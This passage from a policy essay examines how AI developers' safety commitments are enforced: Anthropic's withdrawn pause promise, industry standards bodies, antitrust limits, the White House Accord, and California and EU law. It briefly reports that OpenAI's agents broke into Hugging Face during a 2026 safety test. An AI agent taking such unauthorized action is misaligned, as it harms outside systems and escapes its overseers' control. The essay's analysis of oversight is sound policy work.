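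Anthropic made the most disputed change. It originally promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew that promise. It now commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with similarly capable models has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. The second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors has failed to contain the risk.

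Anthropic (2026) justified the change mainly by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. It added that the American government had come to favor competitiveness over safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more powerful models, such as defenses against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

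The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might only change which company gets there first. But it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. A promise to stop also matters most when rivals keep going, and by its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. It had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. Anthropic also considered writing the rules for more powerful models loosely enough to comply with easily, which would have been less honest than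 openly withdrawing the promise, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

Anthropic has kept other promises, including some that were burdensome. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons into effect, as its policy required, though it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Earlier that month it had narrowed the matching security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. Under the 2026 policy, it set a goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by its own assessment, the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early.

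Dropping the pause commitment hurt Anthropic's reputation, though it is hard to say how much. The company faced no penalty and still came first in the July index, where one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, a group including Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

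Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The original promise would have covered development as well as release. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume without having to show anyone that the reason for pausing has gone away.

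### Safety washing

Critics of corporate ethics codes call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes principles to look responsible or hold off regulation but changes little. Safety washing is the same practice with promises about safety. One reviewer for the index accused AI companies of presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences were marginal. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. King and Lenox had suspected chemical companies of using their membership in Responsible Care in a similar way.

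Defenders can reply that a published promise gives critics something to measure a company against. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and lists the changes, so its critics could show exactly what it had given up. Legislators can use the promises too, and GovAI credits the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

That reply works only for promises clear enough that someone can show they were broken, and nobody can show that a company failed to "consider" a pause. So far, clear promises have also exposed companies to more criticism. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework in both assessments, yet more than 1,000 people condemned the company by name, partly for weakening that framework. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul, never published one, and drew far less attention. Companies that notice this have a reason to promise less or to make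 their promises vaguer.

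## Who can hold AI companies to their promises?

To enforce a safety promise, someone has to find out that a company has broken it and then penalize the company. An enforcer that depends on the company for money has a reason to be lenient.

### Boards and trusts

A company's directors can see more than any outsider and can fire the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give this power to people who answer to a mission as well as to investors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of the OpenAI company, although it held only about 26 percent of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, but when this structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial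 stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a worry about product safety, so the crisis did not test a safety promise. But it showed that directors with full legal authority can lose to employees and investors who can take the business elsewhere.

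### The Frontier Model Forum and the FINRA model

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. But the forum is funded by its members, learns only what they choose to share, and has no system of inspections or fines.

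Several AI companies now want a stronger body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Federal law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm can't escape punishment by leaving.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. The SEC publishes the draft for comment, then approves or rejects it. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony. If a firm disputes a charge, a hearing panel decides the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to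 pay customers about $12.6 million.

Even so, FINRA can miss misconduct outside its authority. Its examiners were inspecting Bernard Madoff's brokerage while he ran his Ponzi scheme through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not regulate.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a new body to review frontier AI models. The federal government would oversee it, industry would probably provide most of the money, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception, and attempts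 to get around safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The mandatory stage would give this body power close to FINRA's, since no large AI company could easily give up the American market. The voluntary stage would not, and the proposal sets no date for moving from one to the other. A review tied to release would also do little about what models do before release. For example, during a safety test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

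OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

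Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight, according to a summary of The Information's reporting on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

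Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and explain how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The last task could be the most useful, because many safety frameworks are vague. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing center, though some members thought the center lacked the resources. The companies also had not explained how the authority would impose penalties.

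### Objections to an industry regulator

Three former government officials and policy researchers raise the main doubts about funding in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations nine days after Hassabis's proposal. They compare a testing body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against this by giving public representatives more board seats than industry has. The article warns that public representatives can also develop conflicts of interest, which can shift the board's priorities.

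Hassabis answers that only industry can supply enough money to hire first-rate researchers and run large tests. The three critics partly agreed. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would let no AI money fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested." That division seems sensible, because whoever writes the standard can make every later test easy to pass. But someone else must then pay the people who write the standards, and those people must know as much as the ones AI companies hire.

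Companies can capture a regulator by controlling its access as well as through money. Outside testers currently need the developer's agreement to test each model release, and they work under nondisclosure agreements. A tester who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. FINRA's examiners don't face this risk, because a broker that refuses to give them documents can lose its right to do business.

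The constitutional objection concerns how much government power a private body may hold. American courts allow such a body to help regulate an industry only if a public agency supervises it and keeps the final say. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court did not strike down FINRA, and its reasoning suggests that an agency could address the objection by reviewing the most severe penalties before they take effect. A body with the power to keep a model off the American market would need a similar arrangement. The Standards Authority avoids the problem as long as it has no government power, but without that power it can't compel anyone to comply.

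Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate," and whose interests they protect. The Standards Authority would define which models need evaluation, so its founders could set terms that suit their own products. 李 reported that some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

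Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this charge. It offers open-source developers seats on the board and exempts models below the frontier, which would spare most startups the expense. But if a company like Cohere later built a frontier model, it would have to follow rules it had no part in writing. The three companies' plan is weaker on this point than Hassabis's because it has no public agency to hear complaints from outsiders. It also may not cover enough of the industry. The organizers did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, which would let those companies free-ride on the others' precautions.

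### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most joint standards under the "rule of reason," weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. An agreement on how to test models for biological weapons risks has a good chance of surviving if it is open to all developers and leaves each free to decide what to sell. Congress has also reduced the risk for standards organizations that notify the government of their work, making them liable only for the actual damage they cause instead of three times that amount.

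An agreement to slow down is far riskier. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to restrict output, and customers could argue that delaying better models does that. Good motives may not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A company that pauses alone doesn't face this problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements.

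In June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Within days, a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public statements of support are weak evidence of one. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks.

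AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption met suspicion. Senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a much broader one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,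 called the request a ruse.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to ease companies' fears. One is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust specialists' answers to a question about joint slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation, saying the major developers had shown that their incentives did not favor safety.

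Government oversight would also help protect penalties from antitrust suits. Courts have protected some stock exchange rules from such suits because the SEC actively supervised them. A private Standards Authority that fined members or told them to delay a release could not count on the same protection, so the three companies have made it harder to give their own body these powers by proceeding without the government.

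International standards bodies are less likely to be suspected of acting as a cartel, since many countries and industries take part. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Companies can pay independent auditors to certify that they meet it. The standard covers how a company organizes its work but does not limit what a model may be able to do.

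### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement, now known as the White House Accord, with President Trump. They promised internal controls to monitor their models, staff with enough authority to keep those models from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

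The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published some:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
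| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises are easier to check than the ones companies made in 2023, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the audits may not mean much. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies are also supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and possibly before the Standards Authority exists to certify anyone. Experience with Responsible Care suggests that an auditor who only confirms that controls exist may not make anyone safer.

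The federal government has other ways of seeing what companies are doing. A June 2026 executive order provided for reviews of powerful models in the 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In October, the White House's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should respond, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). That period should end in February 2027.

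Public money does not guarantee independence. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is supposed to be independent, but the White House recently had the center's officials report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). AI executives are also among President Trump's large political donors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

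### California and the European Union

California and the European Union have given companies' own safety frameworks legal force. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The code, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply, partly by writing a framework and following it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the European Commission may ask them to show by other means that they meet the duties covered by the parts they did not sign.

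| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Code signatories whose models pose "systemic risk," which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the enforcer can see | Published frameworks and reports, incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports and, on demand, documents and the model itself |
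| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Neither system is quite the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed, because no agency has to approve a framework before it takes effect. In California, a company can weaken its own rules if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The law does prohibit a company from leaving a promise on its website while ignoring it, or from making materially false statements about following it. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because the state has no inspectors inside the companies.

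An early dispute over California's SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's fines, so the group could not take the dispute to court itself.

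Private plaintiffs can still use other laws. OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer crime statute over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reported that the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Congress has so far tried and failed to override state AI laws, and a New York law similar to SB 53 is due to take effect in January 2027.

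The size of the fines matters more as the companies grow. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue, which is less than the company might earn by releasing a model an hour early. The EU's maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can restrict the model or order it off the European market. That gives the EU several penalties between a warning and a ban, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. But the Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, and it needs staff who can tell whether a company's account of its model is accurate.
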